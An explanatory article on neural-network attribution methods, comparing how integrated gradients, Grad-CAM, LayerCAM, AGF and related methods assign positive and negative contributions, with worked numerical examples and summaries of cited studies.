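# Splitting activations and gradients by attribution sign to explain neural networks

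## Activations, gradients and signed contributions

Attribution methods explain a single prediction of a neural network by giving each part of the input, or each unit inside the network, a score for its contribution to the result. For images, researchers usually overlay these scores as a heatmap, often with red for positive values and blue for negative ones. A doctor can then check whether a network that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray relied on the lungs or on a mark at the edge of the film.

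Some of these methods also divide a layer's internal values into a part that supports the chosen class and a part that does not. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (Gur, Ali and Wolf, 2021) introduced a leading example, attribution guided factorisation (AGF), for image classifiers. The meanings of red and blue vary among these methods.

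### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one number for each class, such as "husky" or "wolf". These numbers are called class scores, or logits. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods mostly use the scores rather than the probabilities, since the probability of one class can rise merely when the score of another falls.

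Layers of simple units lie between the image and the scores. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. In many image networks, the function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

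A convolutional layer has many small sets of weights. It slides each set across the whole image, producing a grid of activations, one per position, called a feature map. Each set of weights gives one channel with its own feature map. One channel may respond to vertical edges and another, deeper in the network, to dogs' ears. A layer with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid has 100,352 activations for each image.

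The gradient at a unit is the rate at which the class score changes as that unit's activation changes, with the rest of the layer held fixed. Backpropagation computes all the gradients in one backward pass from the score to the image. At each ReLU, it multiplies the gradient by one if the unit was on and by zero if it was off. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that, because of this switching, the gradient jumps as units turn on or off and tends to reflect local detail more than the whole object.

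Let x stand for the activations of a layer, with x(c,i) the activation in channel c at position i. The image itself counts as a layer whose channels are red, green and blue. Let t be the class under explanation and yᵗ its score. The gradient at the same place is then

∇x(c,i) = ∂yᵗ / ∂x(c,i).

The positive part of a number a is a⁺ = max(a, 0) and its negative part is a⁻ = min(a, 0), so a = a⁺ + a⁻. In examples too small to need channels and positions, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three inputs.

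### Contributions in a linear score

Suppose the class score is yᵗ = 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.5x₃, and the inputs are 3, 1 and 2.

| Input | Value | Weight (also the gradient) | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 2 | +6 |
| x₂ | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| x₃ | 2 | 0.5 | +1 |

The contributions add up to the score, 3. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 6, and setting x₂ to zero raises it by 4. Setting both to zero lowers it by 2, which is the sum of their contributions. The same holds for every combination of inputs, so anyone who accepts that zero means "absent" has no reason to dispute these contributions.

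Ranking the inputs by gradient alone gives a different order, since x₂ has the largest gradient in size but x₁ makes the largest contribution. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, one that returns 1.05 times the stake over ten years and one that returns 10 times. The gradient is the return on an extra dollar, so it is much larger for the second investment. But if someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first would contribute 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second only 10,000 (the paper misprints this as 1,000).

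The gradient and the contribution can also have opposite signs. If x₂ were −1, its gradient would still be −4 but its contribution would be +4, so raising x₂ would lower the score even though its current value adds to the score. This cannot happen after a ReLU, because activations there are never negative, and the product of activation and gradient has the gradient's sign wherever the activation is positive. It can happen at the input image, because preprocessing commonly makes some pixel values negative.

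### Why a deep network has no unique division

Attributions cannot in general add up to the network's score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this using a network that outputs 5 for every image. No pixel affects the output, so every attribution should be zero, and their sum is 0 instead of 5. Attributions can add up to the difference between the score and the score at a reference input, called the baseline. The user has to choose the baseline, and black, blurred and average images are all in use.

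Multiplication causes a more serious problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the score x₁ · x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Removing either input, or both, lowers the score from 1 to 0. No pair of additive contributions can match all three changes. Contributions of 1 each match the single removals but add up to 2, while contributions of one half each add up correctly but understate the effect of removing either input alone.

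For a given method, the split between the inputs depends on the baseline. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input. If the path starts at (0, 0), the method gives one half to each input. If it starts at (1, 0), x₁ never changes, and the method gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid, each for its own comparison.

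Inputs normally have joint effects in a deep network, because many of its units switch on or off depending on several inputs at once. Ancona and colleagues compared five common attribution methods and proved that their attributions match the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs only when the model behaves linearly. One number per input can't record joint effects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there is only one prediction to divide but as many unknowns as inputs, so infinitely many sets of attributions add up to the prediction.

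Researchers therefore impose extra requirements to narrow the choice. Two popular requirements are that attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, and that an input which does not interact with the others gets the attribution it would get on its own. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, when the class of possible models is rich enough, methods that meet both requirements are not guaranteed to help a user beat random guessing at tasks such as spotting a spurious feature.

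### Two questions and two families of methods

Gur and colleagues distinguish between using a heatmap to find the pixels that affect the classification most and using it to find the pixels that belong to the class. The two sets of pixels can differ greatly. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map of influence would highlight the snow most, though the snow isn't part of the wolf. Samek and colleagues, who warn that "a heatmap is not a segmentation mask," give the subtler example of a handwritten 3. The empty space on its left is strong evidence for a 3, because a stroke there would suggest an 8, but an outline of the digit would not include that space.

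AGF is meant to find the pixels that belong to the class. Whether it does so is harder to check than whether pixels influence the score, which anyone can measure by changing the image and running the network again. The standard for which pixels belong to a wolf has to come from people, because training on image labels alone provides no object outlines.

Gur and colleagues also sort most existing methods into two families. Gradient-based methods start from the ordinary backpropagated gradient and often multiply it by the activation at the same unit. They include integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients.

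Relevance-propagating methods start from the class score and pass it down layer by layer as a quantity called relevance. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it. In the simplest case, it does so in proportion to what each contributed. In the linear example above, a unit with relevance 3 would pass down +6, −4 and +1, and a unit with relevance 30 would pass down +60, −40 and +10. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same from one layer to the next.

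Gur and colleagues see complementary weaknesses in the two families. Grad-CAM distinguishes between classes in the same picture, but only on the coarse grid of a late layer. Relevance methods give sharp pixel-level maps, but several of them produce much the same map for different classes. AGF combines elements of both. The two families are not entirely separate, though, since Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, one of the basic relevance rules is equivalent to multiplying the input by its gradient.

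### Three meanings of a sign

A sign can indicate whether an input or unit raises (positive) or lowers (negative) the class score. It can instead indicate whether a unit matters more (positive) or less (negative) than its neighbours, regardless of the direction of its effect. Or it can indicate whether a place in the image belongs to the chosen class (positive) or to the rest of the picture (negative).

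An attribution's sign is usually read as the direction of its effect. Ancona and colleagues describe heatmaps this way, and *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) applies the same reading to raw gradients in scans of blood vessels, where a positive value pushes the prediction towards "vessel" and a negative one towards "background". In *Relative Attributing Propagation*, Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) use sign to show relative importance, separating units by "the amount of each contribution, not the direction". In AGF, Gur and colleagues use sign to mark the class region, treating positive values as part of class t and all others as outside it.

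The three can differ on every input. In the earlier example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ contributed +6, −4 and +1. Here x₁ is a patch of snow, while x₂ and x₃ lie on the wolf. For relative importance, we subtract the average size of the contributions, about 3.7, from the size of each one. This only roughly approximates the procedure of Nam and colleagues, but it has the same effect on a strong negative contribution.

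| Meaning of the sign | x₁ (+6, snow) | x₂ (−4, wolf) | x₃ (+1, wolf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of effect | + | − | + |
| Relative importance | + | + | − |
| Class region | − | + | + |

Negative evidence in the directional sense does exist. When Ancona and colleagues blanked out pixels of a handwritten digit, starting with those that had the lowest attributions, the class score rose. On Inception V3, a much larger network for photographs, the gradient-based methods they tested predicted the sign poorly and produced speckled maps. Nam and colleagues found a related problem with relevance propagation. They stopped using direction as the criterion because the same spots on an object tend to receive both large positive and large negative relevance, which cancel or alternate from pixel to pixel.

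### Removal tests and mask tests

A removal test deletes pixels in the order an explanation ranks them and records how the prediction changes. Samek and colleagues replaced small patches with random values, starting with the most relevant, so a good ranking makes the class score fall quickly.

Negative perturbation removes pixels in the opposite order, from least to most relevant. Gur and colleagues apply it to VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They plot the network's accuracy against the share of the image removed. A larger area under this curve is better, because accuracy should stay high while only unimportant pixels are being removed.

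A mask test compares the explanation with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Gur and colleagues take the positive part of the map as the predicted object if the method produces both signs, and otherwise threshold the map at its mean value. They report pixel accuracy, which is the share of pixels on which map and outline agree, and mean average precision, which also rises when object pixels rank above the rest. Both kinds of test have faults. Deletion produces images unlike any the network was trained on, and a mask test gives a lower score to a map that correctly highlights the snow.

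Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, designed a test that compares attribution signs with a mask. The score is the average of the share of positive attribution inside the mask and the share of negative attribution outside it. Signs scattered without regard to the mask score 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus tried 11 networks on pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays. Raw gradients, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP (a close relative of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines) all scored between 0.495 and 0.504.

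The ranking of pixels did slightly better than the signs. On the pet photographs, Cedro and Chlebus selected as many top-ranked pixels as the animal's outline contained, and for integrated gradients 33 to 36 per cent of them lay on the animal. Animals fill about 30 per cent of the picture on average, so high values fall on the animal slightly more often than its area would predict, while the signs show no such tendency. This pattern would arise if strong positive and strong negative values sat side by side on the animal, much as Nam and colleagues describe. Cedro and Chlebus conclude only that their measure distinguishes poorly between these particular methods.

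## Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM as products of activation and gradient

In a linear score, an input's contribution is its weight times its value. A deep network has no single weight for each input, but the gradient can take its place. The simplest method of this kind, gradient times input, gives the unit in channel c at position i the value

x(c,i) · ∇x(c,i).

Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and AGF's map M are all variations on the product of activation and gradient. They use different gradients, and the choice of gradient can change the sign of the result.

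### Integrated gradients

The gradient at the image is a poor guide to an input's effect where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x an attribution of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

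Integrated gradients instead multiplies the total change in each input by the average gradient along the straight path from the baseline x′:

IG(c,i) = (x(c,i) − x′(c,i)) · ∫₀¹ ∇x(c,i) at the point x′ + s(x − x′) ds,

where s runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is one half, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In practice a program replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the cost at 20 to 300 calls to the network.

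Small steps along the path, each multiplied by the gradient at that point, add up to the whole change in the score. The attributions therefore sum to yᵗ(x) − yᵗ(x′), a property called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. A positive value is a contribution to an increase in the score from the baseline to the image, and a negative value is a contribution to a decrease.

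The sign of an integrated gradients attribution depends on the baseline. Suppose a dark pixel has value x = 0.2 and the score is 5x. Against a black baseline of 0, the attribution is 5 × (0.2 − 0) = +1. Against a white baseline of 1, it is 5 × (0.2 − 1) = −4. The network, image and gradient are the same in both cases, but the pixel raises the score relative to black and lowers it relative to white.

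Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline for which the network's score is near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. They also prove that the straight line from baseline to input is the only path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal attributions. Sarpong and Commey consider such proofs a good argument for the method, but point out that each proof covers only certain kinds of attribution and path, chosen in advance.

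One can apply integrated gradients at a hidden layer by treating the layers above it as a separate network. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that follows a straight line from the baseline image's activations to the real image's. If everything the network uses passes through that layer, the attributions still add up to the difference in score between the two images. But two networks that compute the same function can have different hidden layers, and so get different attributions. Lucas and colleagues also find the baseline harder to justify at a hidden layer. A black image can plausibly represent the absence of any content, but it is unclear which activations would represent the absence of, say, an ear.

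### When gradient times input gives the same answer

In a ReLU network without biases, and with a baseline of zero, the path makes no difference. Suppose someone multiplies every input by a positive number s. Each unit in the first layer adds up weighted inputs and no constant, so its sum also grows by the factor s. The ReLU preserves the factor, because max(sz, 0) = s · max(z, 0). The same happens in every later layer, and therefore

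yᵗ(sx) = s · yᵗ(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to x(c,i) gives s times the gradient at sx on the left and s times the gradient at x on the right, so the two gradients are equal. Every point on the path from zero to the image has the form sx, so the average gradient along the path is the gradient at the image, and integrated gradients reduces to x(c,i) · ∇x(c,i).

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this result to compute integrated gradients with a single forward and backward pass. But most standard image classifiers, including VGG-19, have biases. The one-input example above also has biases, which is why the two methods disagree there.

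The biases account for the whole gap between gradient times input and the score. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) restates the identity behind FullGrad, which is that the score of any ReLU network equals the sum of each input times its gradient plus the sum of each bias times its gradient. At x = 2 in the example, the input term is 0 and the bias outside the ReLU contributes the entire score of 1. Gradient times input leaves that 1 unassigned, while integrated gradients attributes it to the input.

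Ancona and colleagues brought two relevance methods into the same scheme. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by the slope f′(z) at each nonlinear unit, where z is the sum entering the unit and f is the function applied to it. They proved that the two methods also amount to the input (or its change from the baseline) times a gradient, with something else in place of the slope:

- ε-LRP, a basic relevance rule, uses f(z)/z.
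- DeepLIFT, which compares each unit with its state at the baseline, uses (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄), where z̄ is the sum entering the unit at the baseline.

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope: 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. ε-LRP therefore matches gradient times input in ReLU networks. If the network also has no biases and the baseline is zero, then z̄ is zero everywhere, DeepLIFT matches too, and all four methods agree on every sign.

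These methods give different results in other cases. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was close to integrated gradients on most tasks but failed in networks that multiply activations together. ε-LRP gave no meaningful maps with sigmoid or softplus units, whose output is not zero when their input is zero.

Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion, which removes one pixel and records how far the score falls, is also a product of activation and gradient. It equals the pixel's value times the average gradient as that pixel alone goes from zero to its actual value, whereas integrated gradients averages the gradient as all the pixels change together. In their test on a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high values to the empty middle of the digit and occlusion did not. When they removed the top-ranked pixels, occlusion's ranking changed the score faster at first, but after about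 20 pixels integrated gradients did better. Filling one empty pixel hardly matters, but filling the whole middle would make the digit stop looking like a zero. The sign of a pixel's attribution therefore describes its effect alone under occlusion and its share in a joint change under integrated gradients.

### Does the sign depend on the length of the path?

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, treat integrated gradients as one of a family of methods that average gradients over altered copies of an image. They vary how far the averaging extends from the image towards the baseline, and call this distance the perturbation level. They prove that the sign of the average gradient can change with this level, and conclude that a negative sign does not necessarily mean a negative contribution.

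This can happen when the score rises and then falls. Suppose a pixel has a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and the score is 0 when the pixel is 0, 2 when it is 0.5 and 1 when it is 1. The score rises by 1 over the whole path, so the average gradient is +1. It falls by 1 over the half of the path nearest the image, a distance of 0.5, so the average gradient there is −2. The proof uses a similar case, a single pixel whose effect on the score oscillates at one frequency.

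This is only a limited problem for integrated gradients, because the standard method always averages over the whole path, leaving no level to vary once the user has chosen a baseline. In the example, +1 correctly reflects a higher score at 1 than at 0, and −2 correctly reflects a lower score at 1 than at 0.5. Completeness already implies this dependence on the baseline. The result is a bigger problem for images with many pixels, where completeness fixes only the total and individual signs can still depend on the path. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that the sign can change on many pixels as well as one.

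The argument also does not cover every case. In a bias-free ReLU network with a zero baseline, the gradient is the same along the whole path, so shortening the path cannot change any sign. The proposition also concerns the average gradient before it is multiplied by x − x′, which reverses the sign wherever a pixel lies below its baseline value. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave Grad-CAM outside their framework. AGF's M uses only the gradient at the image itself, so it has no perturbation level either.

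Mehrpanah and colleagues' remedy is to square the gradients before averaging, which discards the sign. They tested it on ImageNet by deleting the top-ranked pixels first, where a lower score is better. Squaring lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.204 to 0.187, and that of a version that skips the multiplication by the input from 0.182 to 0.168. The reported uncertainties are 0.007 to 0.009, so the gains are modest. The comparison is also an odd test of signs because, following a minus sign in their formula, they ranked pixels for the unsquared methods by the negative of the gradient, which reverses the usual reading of positive values as support.

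### Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and AGF's map M

Integrated gradients on raw pixels tends to give grainy maps. Grad-CAM works instead at a late convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient over all Z positions of a feature map, which gives each channel one weight:

g(c) = (1/Z) · Σᵢ ∇x(c,i).

Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero with a ReLU. On VGG-16 the result is a 14-by-14 map, which is enlarged to the size of the image.

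This averaging (or pooling) of gradients loses nothing in classifiers that average each channel over the image and then take a weighted sum of those averages, because every position in a channel has the same gradient. An older method, CAM, works only on such networks, and Grad-CAM generalises it. In VGG-19, fully connected layers give each position its own weights, so the gradients within one channel can differ in size and sign.

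LayerCAM keeps a separate gradient for each position but sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying by the activations. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers, credits this with recovering fine detail from shallower layers. AGF's M keeps the negative gradients, averages the products over all C channels, sets negative averages to zero and divides the map by its maximum.

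| Method | Formula | Gradient used | Negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | x(c,i) · ∇x(c,i) | At the image | Kept |
| Integrated gradients | (x(c,i) − x′(c,i)) · path average of ∇x(c,i) | Averaged along a path | Kept |
| Grad-CAM | (Σ_c g(c) · x(c,i))⁺ | Averaged over positions | Dropped after adding channels |
| LayerCAM | (Σ_c (∇x(c,i))⁺ · x(c,i))⁺ | At each position | Dropped before adding channels |
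| AGF's M | ((1/C) · Σ_c x(c,i) · ∇x(c,i))⁺ ÷ its maximum | At each position | Dropped after adding channels |

Gur and colleagues present M as similar to both integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Like integrated gradients, M multiplies each unit's value by that unit's gradient. Like Grad-CAM, it combines the channels into one map and removes the negative part. But M uses no baseline or path, so its values do not add up to a difference in score, and a unit gets zero where the score is locally flat. M also does not pool gradients across positions, so each position keeps the sign of its own gradient. AGF combines M with other maps and computes M's gradients from an adjusted class score.

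Apart from the final ReLU and the scaling, M is the same as HiResCAM, which *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes as a correction to Grad-CAM. The correction matters even with one channel and two positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM before scaling (mean gradient 1) | 1 | 2 |
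| Element-wise product | 3 | −2 |
| LayerCAM | 3 | 0 |
| M | 1 | 0 |

A small increase in the activation at position 2 would lower the class score, yet Grad-CAM marks that position as the strongest support for the class. If the layers above are linear and have no biases, the score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. The element-wise products also add up to 1, but Grad-CAM's values add up to 3.

In any channel, Grad-CAM can keep the pattern of the feature map or reverse its sign everywhere, but it can't reverse the sign at only some positions. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the whole channel counts either for the class or against it.

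Adding up the channels can hide evidence even without pooling. Suppose that at one position the product is +5 in one channel and −5 in another. The total is 0, so M has the same value there as at a position where both products are 0. LayerCAM gives 5 at the first position because it keeps the positive contribution and drops the negative one. SplitCAM keeps both, in separate streams.

### What the final ReLU discards

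Selvaraju and colleagues give two reasons for the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM. They want only the features with a positive influence on the class, and they expect the negative places to belong to other categories in the picture. They therefore use the sign to indicate both the direction of a feature's effect on the class score and whether a place belongs to the class. These may well coincide in a photograph of a cat and a dog, since the dog can lower the score for "cat", but they differ for the wolf in the snow, where the background raises the score for "wolf". Selvaraju and colleagues also report that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes cover more than the chosen class and locate objects less well.

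Negating the gradients flips the sign of every channel weight, so the ReLU keeps exactly the values it dropped before. If the totals at two positions are 4 and −3, ordinary Grad-CAM shows (4, 0) and the negated version shows (0, 3). Selvaraju and colleagues call the second map a counterfactual explanation because removing the highlighted regions should make the network more confident in the class. They illustrate this with the cat and the dog but do not measure how often it holds. Negation cannot recover what pooling has already lost. In the earlier two-position example, the negated map is (0, 0), although position 2 counts against the class.

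In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated a 2022 study by Wang and Wang and examined Grad-CAM maps without the ReLU. They used a VGG-16 network trained to tell bird species apart, and images where the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. In every image they show, ordinary Grad-CAM had much larger negative areas than positive ones, the opposite of what Wang and Wang had claimed. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but could not confirm this because the original study did not describe its procedure.

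Zero is also a questionable dividing line for a more basic reason. Jeong and colleagues note that adding the same function to every class score changes the gradient of every score but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. Suppose an activation of 1 has a gradient of +2 for "cat" and +3 for "dog". Subtracting four times that activation from both scores changes the gradients to −2 and −1, so the place turns from red to blue for both animals. The network's predictions stay the same, and the gradient for "dog" is still larger by 1. A shared term of this kind could produce large negative areas for every class. It would also fit Eriksson and colleagues' observation that ordinary maps for the top two species looked much alike, though they did not test this explanation.

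Wang and Wang's method removes any such shared term. It subtracts a weighted average of all other classes' maps from the chosen class's map, with the most weight on the closest rivals. Eriksson and colleagues tested the resulting signs by keeping only the positive or only the negative regions of each image and blurring the rest. They then measured the chosen species' share of the combined probability of the top two species.

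| Species being explained | Original image | Grad-CAM, positive kept | Contrastive, positive kept | Grad-CAM, negative kept | Contrastive, negative kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Second most probable | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The contrastive signs separate the two species much better. Keeping only the negative regions of ordinary Grad-CAM raised the second species' share from 0.29 to 0.40, although counter-evidence should have lowered it. But the contrastive sign shows only why the network preferred one species to its rivals, so a feature that supports two similar birds equally may get a value near zero.

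An attribution near zero can therefore mean either that there is no evidence or that evidence for and against a class cancels out. Jeong and colleagues try to separate these cases with two maps. Their networks output an amount of evidence for each class, and a formula converts these amounts into a degree of belief in each class and a remainder that represents missing evidence. The first map is high where no strongly believed class has much attribution. The second is high where two classes, each with a belief above 0.1, both have strong and similar attributions. For a photograph of a cat, one network's belief was 0.35 for "cat" and 0.37 for "dog", and the second map highlighted the face and upper body.

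Conflict here means that two classes both have positive attribution at the same place, which is different from negative attribution. The +5 and −5 inside a single class would still be hidden. The conflict map also may not always work as defined. In a picture of a parachutist above the Statue of Liberty, the network's prediction was split between "parachute" and "church". Jeong and colleagues describe conflict on two separate objects with little overlap, though their formula should give high values only where the classes overlap. They also ran a removal test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Removing the pixels with the most conflict first scored 0.41, against 0.33 for the reverse order. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small compared with the reported uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.07.

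### Integrating gradients inside Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM takes its gradient only at the image itself, so it can fail where the output is nearly flat, as gradient times input does. Lucas and colleagues show a photograph of guitar picks that VGG-19 classified with a probability of 100 per cent, but the Grad-CAM map was too faint to see. This is partly because the map was computed from the probability, which could hardly rise any further. Selvaraju and colleagues define Grad-CAM on the class score before the softmax, which avoids saturation in the softmax, but units in earlier layers can still saturate.

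Two hybrids use the path from integrated gradients. Integrated Grad-CAM, a 2021 method that Lucas and colleagues compare with their own, feeds the network a series of images between the baseline and the real image. It computes a Grad-CAM map for each, using the change in activation from the baseline, and averages the maps. Because it applies the ReLU before averaging, negative values at one step cannot offset positive values at another. A position with totals of +3 on half the path and −3 on the other half ends up with +1.5 instead of 0.

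RSI-Grad-CAM, the method of Lucas and colleagues, integrates before averaging over each channel. As the image changes from the baseline to its final form, the method multiplies each small change in a unit's activation by the gradient at that point and adds up the results to get the unit's share of the total change in score. It averages these shares over each channel to get the channel's weight, then combines the weighted feature maps as Grad-CAM does. Lucas and colleagues compared the three methods on 12,525 ImageNet photographs that VGG-19 had classified correctly. Before scaling, Grad-CAM's values were often so close to zero that dividing by their range became unreliable. They report that RSI-Grad-CAM was more stable and that its maps focused better on the object.

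Both hybrids handle flat stretches, but they keep Grad-CAM's pooling and therefore its problem with signs. If the gradients in the two-position example stay at 3 and −1 while the activations grow from zero to 1 and 2, the basic form of RSI-Grad-CAM correctly computes shares of +3 and −2. It then averages these shares to 0.5 and multiplies the activations by that average, which gives (0.5, 1). Position 2 again appears to support the class most, even though it lowers the score.

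## Feature interactions and the sign of an attribution

Gur and colleagues call the product of activation and gradient in AGF's map M the "input-gradient interaction". Elsewhere, an interaction is a part of the score that depends jointly on two or more features, such as pixels, words or hidden units. The linear score 2x₁ − 4x₂ has no interactions in this second sense, but its products of activation and gradient are 2x₁ and −4x₂.

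The two meanings are connected because a unit's gradient can depend on other units. In the score x₁ · x₂, the gradient at x₁ is x₂, so the activation–gradient product for x₁ is x₁x₂, the whole joint effect. The product for x₂ is the same. An activation–gradient product can therefore mix a unit's own effect with its joint effects with other units, and the result can have a different sign from either part.

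### Independent effects and interaction effects

A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function as a sum of simple terms. Let f be the class score, x′ the baseline and Δᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ the change in feature i. Up to second order,

f(x) ≈ f(x′) + Σᵢ fᵢ · Δᵢ + ½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ · Δᵢ · Δⱼ,

where fᵢ and fᵢⱼ are the first and second derivatives at the baseline. Higher orders add terms such as Δ₁²Δ₂. A term that contains only one feature is an independent effect. A term that contains several is an interaction effect, and it vanishes as soon as any one of them returns to its baseline value.

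Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, add up all the terms that contain exactly the same set of features. The score then equals its baseline value, plus one independent effect per feature, plus one interaction effect per set of features. They prove that this interaction effect is the same as the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that needs no derivatives. For two features it is

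f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither),

where an absent feature takes its baseline value. This is useful for ReLU networks, which have no proper Taylor expansion because they consist of linear pieces joined at sharp bends. Deng and colleagues apply their theory to such networks only by way of a smooth approximation.

The paper's example is a network that recognises study rooms with the score 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book, where each object is either present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, the score is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects share an interaction effect of 2. Every attribution method has to allocate that 2 among the objects.

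### How fourteen methods share out the effects

Deng and colleagues show that fourteen methods can all be written as weighted sums of these effects. Eight of them follow one of four patterns.

| Method | Share of its own independent effect | Share of each interaction it takes part in |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, ε-LRP, Grad-CAM | First-order term only | None |
| Occlusion of one feature | All | All of it, for every feature involved |
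| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | All | In proportion to the feature's exponent |
| Shapley value, Deep SHAP | All | Equal shares |

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Deep SHAP applies it layer by layer. For the term x₁²x₂x₃², the Shapley value assigns one third to each feature, while integrated gradients assigns two fifths each to x₁ and x₃ and one fifth to x₂. The other six methods average over several baselines, mask whole patches, or treat positive and negative contributions separately.

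Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a fair split. The terms a method uses should cover nearly the whole score. No feature should receive part of an effect it plays no role in. The shares of each effect should add up to that effect. Gradient times input, ε-LRP and Grad-CAM fail the first principle. Occlusion fails the third. In the study room example, it gives 5 to the book and 2 each to the desk and lamp, which adds up to 9 when the score is only 5.

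LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor, two relevance rules that separate positive from negative contributions, fail the second principle because they assign some of the interaction among negative contributors to positive ones. Separating the signs doesn't necessarily cause this failure, since a DeepLIFT variant called RevealCancel also separates them and meets all three principles. Integrated gradients, expected gradients (integrated gradients averaged over many baselines), the Shapley value, Deep SHAP and ordinary DeepLIFT also meet all three.

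The experimental support is modest. Deng and colleagues compared seven of their formulas with the actual attributions on a small network for handwritten digits, and the average error was at most 2.69 per cent. But the baseline was a randomly perturbed copy of the input, so the test provides little evidence about a distant baseline such as a black image. On ImageNet photographs, methods that met all three principles located objects only slightly better on average.

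### A feature that changes sides

Suppose the score for "cat" is f = 2a − ab, with a = 2, b = 3 and a baseline of zero. Feature a might be a pointed ear, which supports "cat" on its own but counts against "cat" when b, a long muzzle, is also present. The score is 4 − 6 = −2. Feature a has an independent effect of +4, b has none, and their interaction effect is −6.

The gradient is 2 − b = −1 for a and −a = −2 for b, so gradient times input gives −2 to a and −6 to b. These sum to −8 instead of −2 because each feature receives the whole interaction.

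Along the straight path from zero, the gradient for a falls evenly from 2 to −1 and averages 0.5. The gradient for b falls from 0 to −2 and averages −1. Integrated gradients therefore gives 2 × 0.5 = +1 to a and 3 × (−1) = −3 to b. These attributions add up to the score.

So feature a counts against the class under one method and for it under the other. If a receives a share w of the interaction, its attribution is 4 − 6w, which is positive only when w is below two thirds. Both signs are valid, because removing a from the complete image raises the score from −2 to 0, while adding a to the empty baseline raises it from 0 to 4.

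Anyone who sorts features by sign into supporting and opposing groups has therefore already chosen a sharing rule. If a and b were two positions in a single-channel layer, both products of activation and gradient would be negative, and AGF's M would show neither.

The three principles do not determine the sign of an attribution either, since integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy them but can give the same feature opposite signs. Take f = 3.5a − a²b with a = 1, b = 6 and a zero baseline, so that the score is −2.5 and the interaction effect is −6. Integrated gradients divides the interaction effect in proportion to the exponents, so a receives two thirds of it and has an attribution of 3.5 − 4 = −0.5. The Shapley value divides it equally, so the attribution of a is 3.5 − 3 = +0.5.

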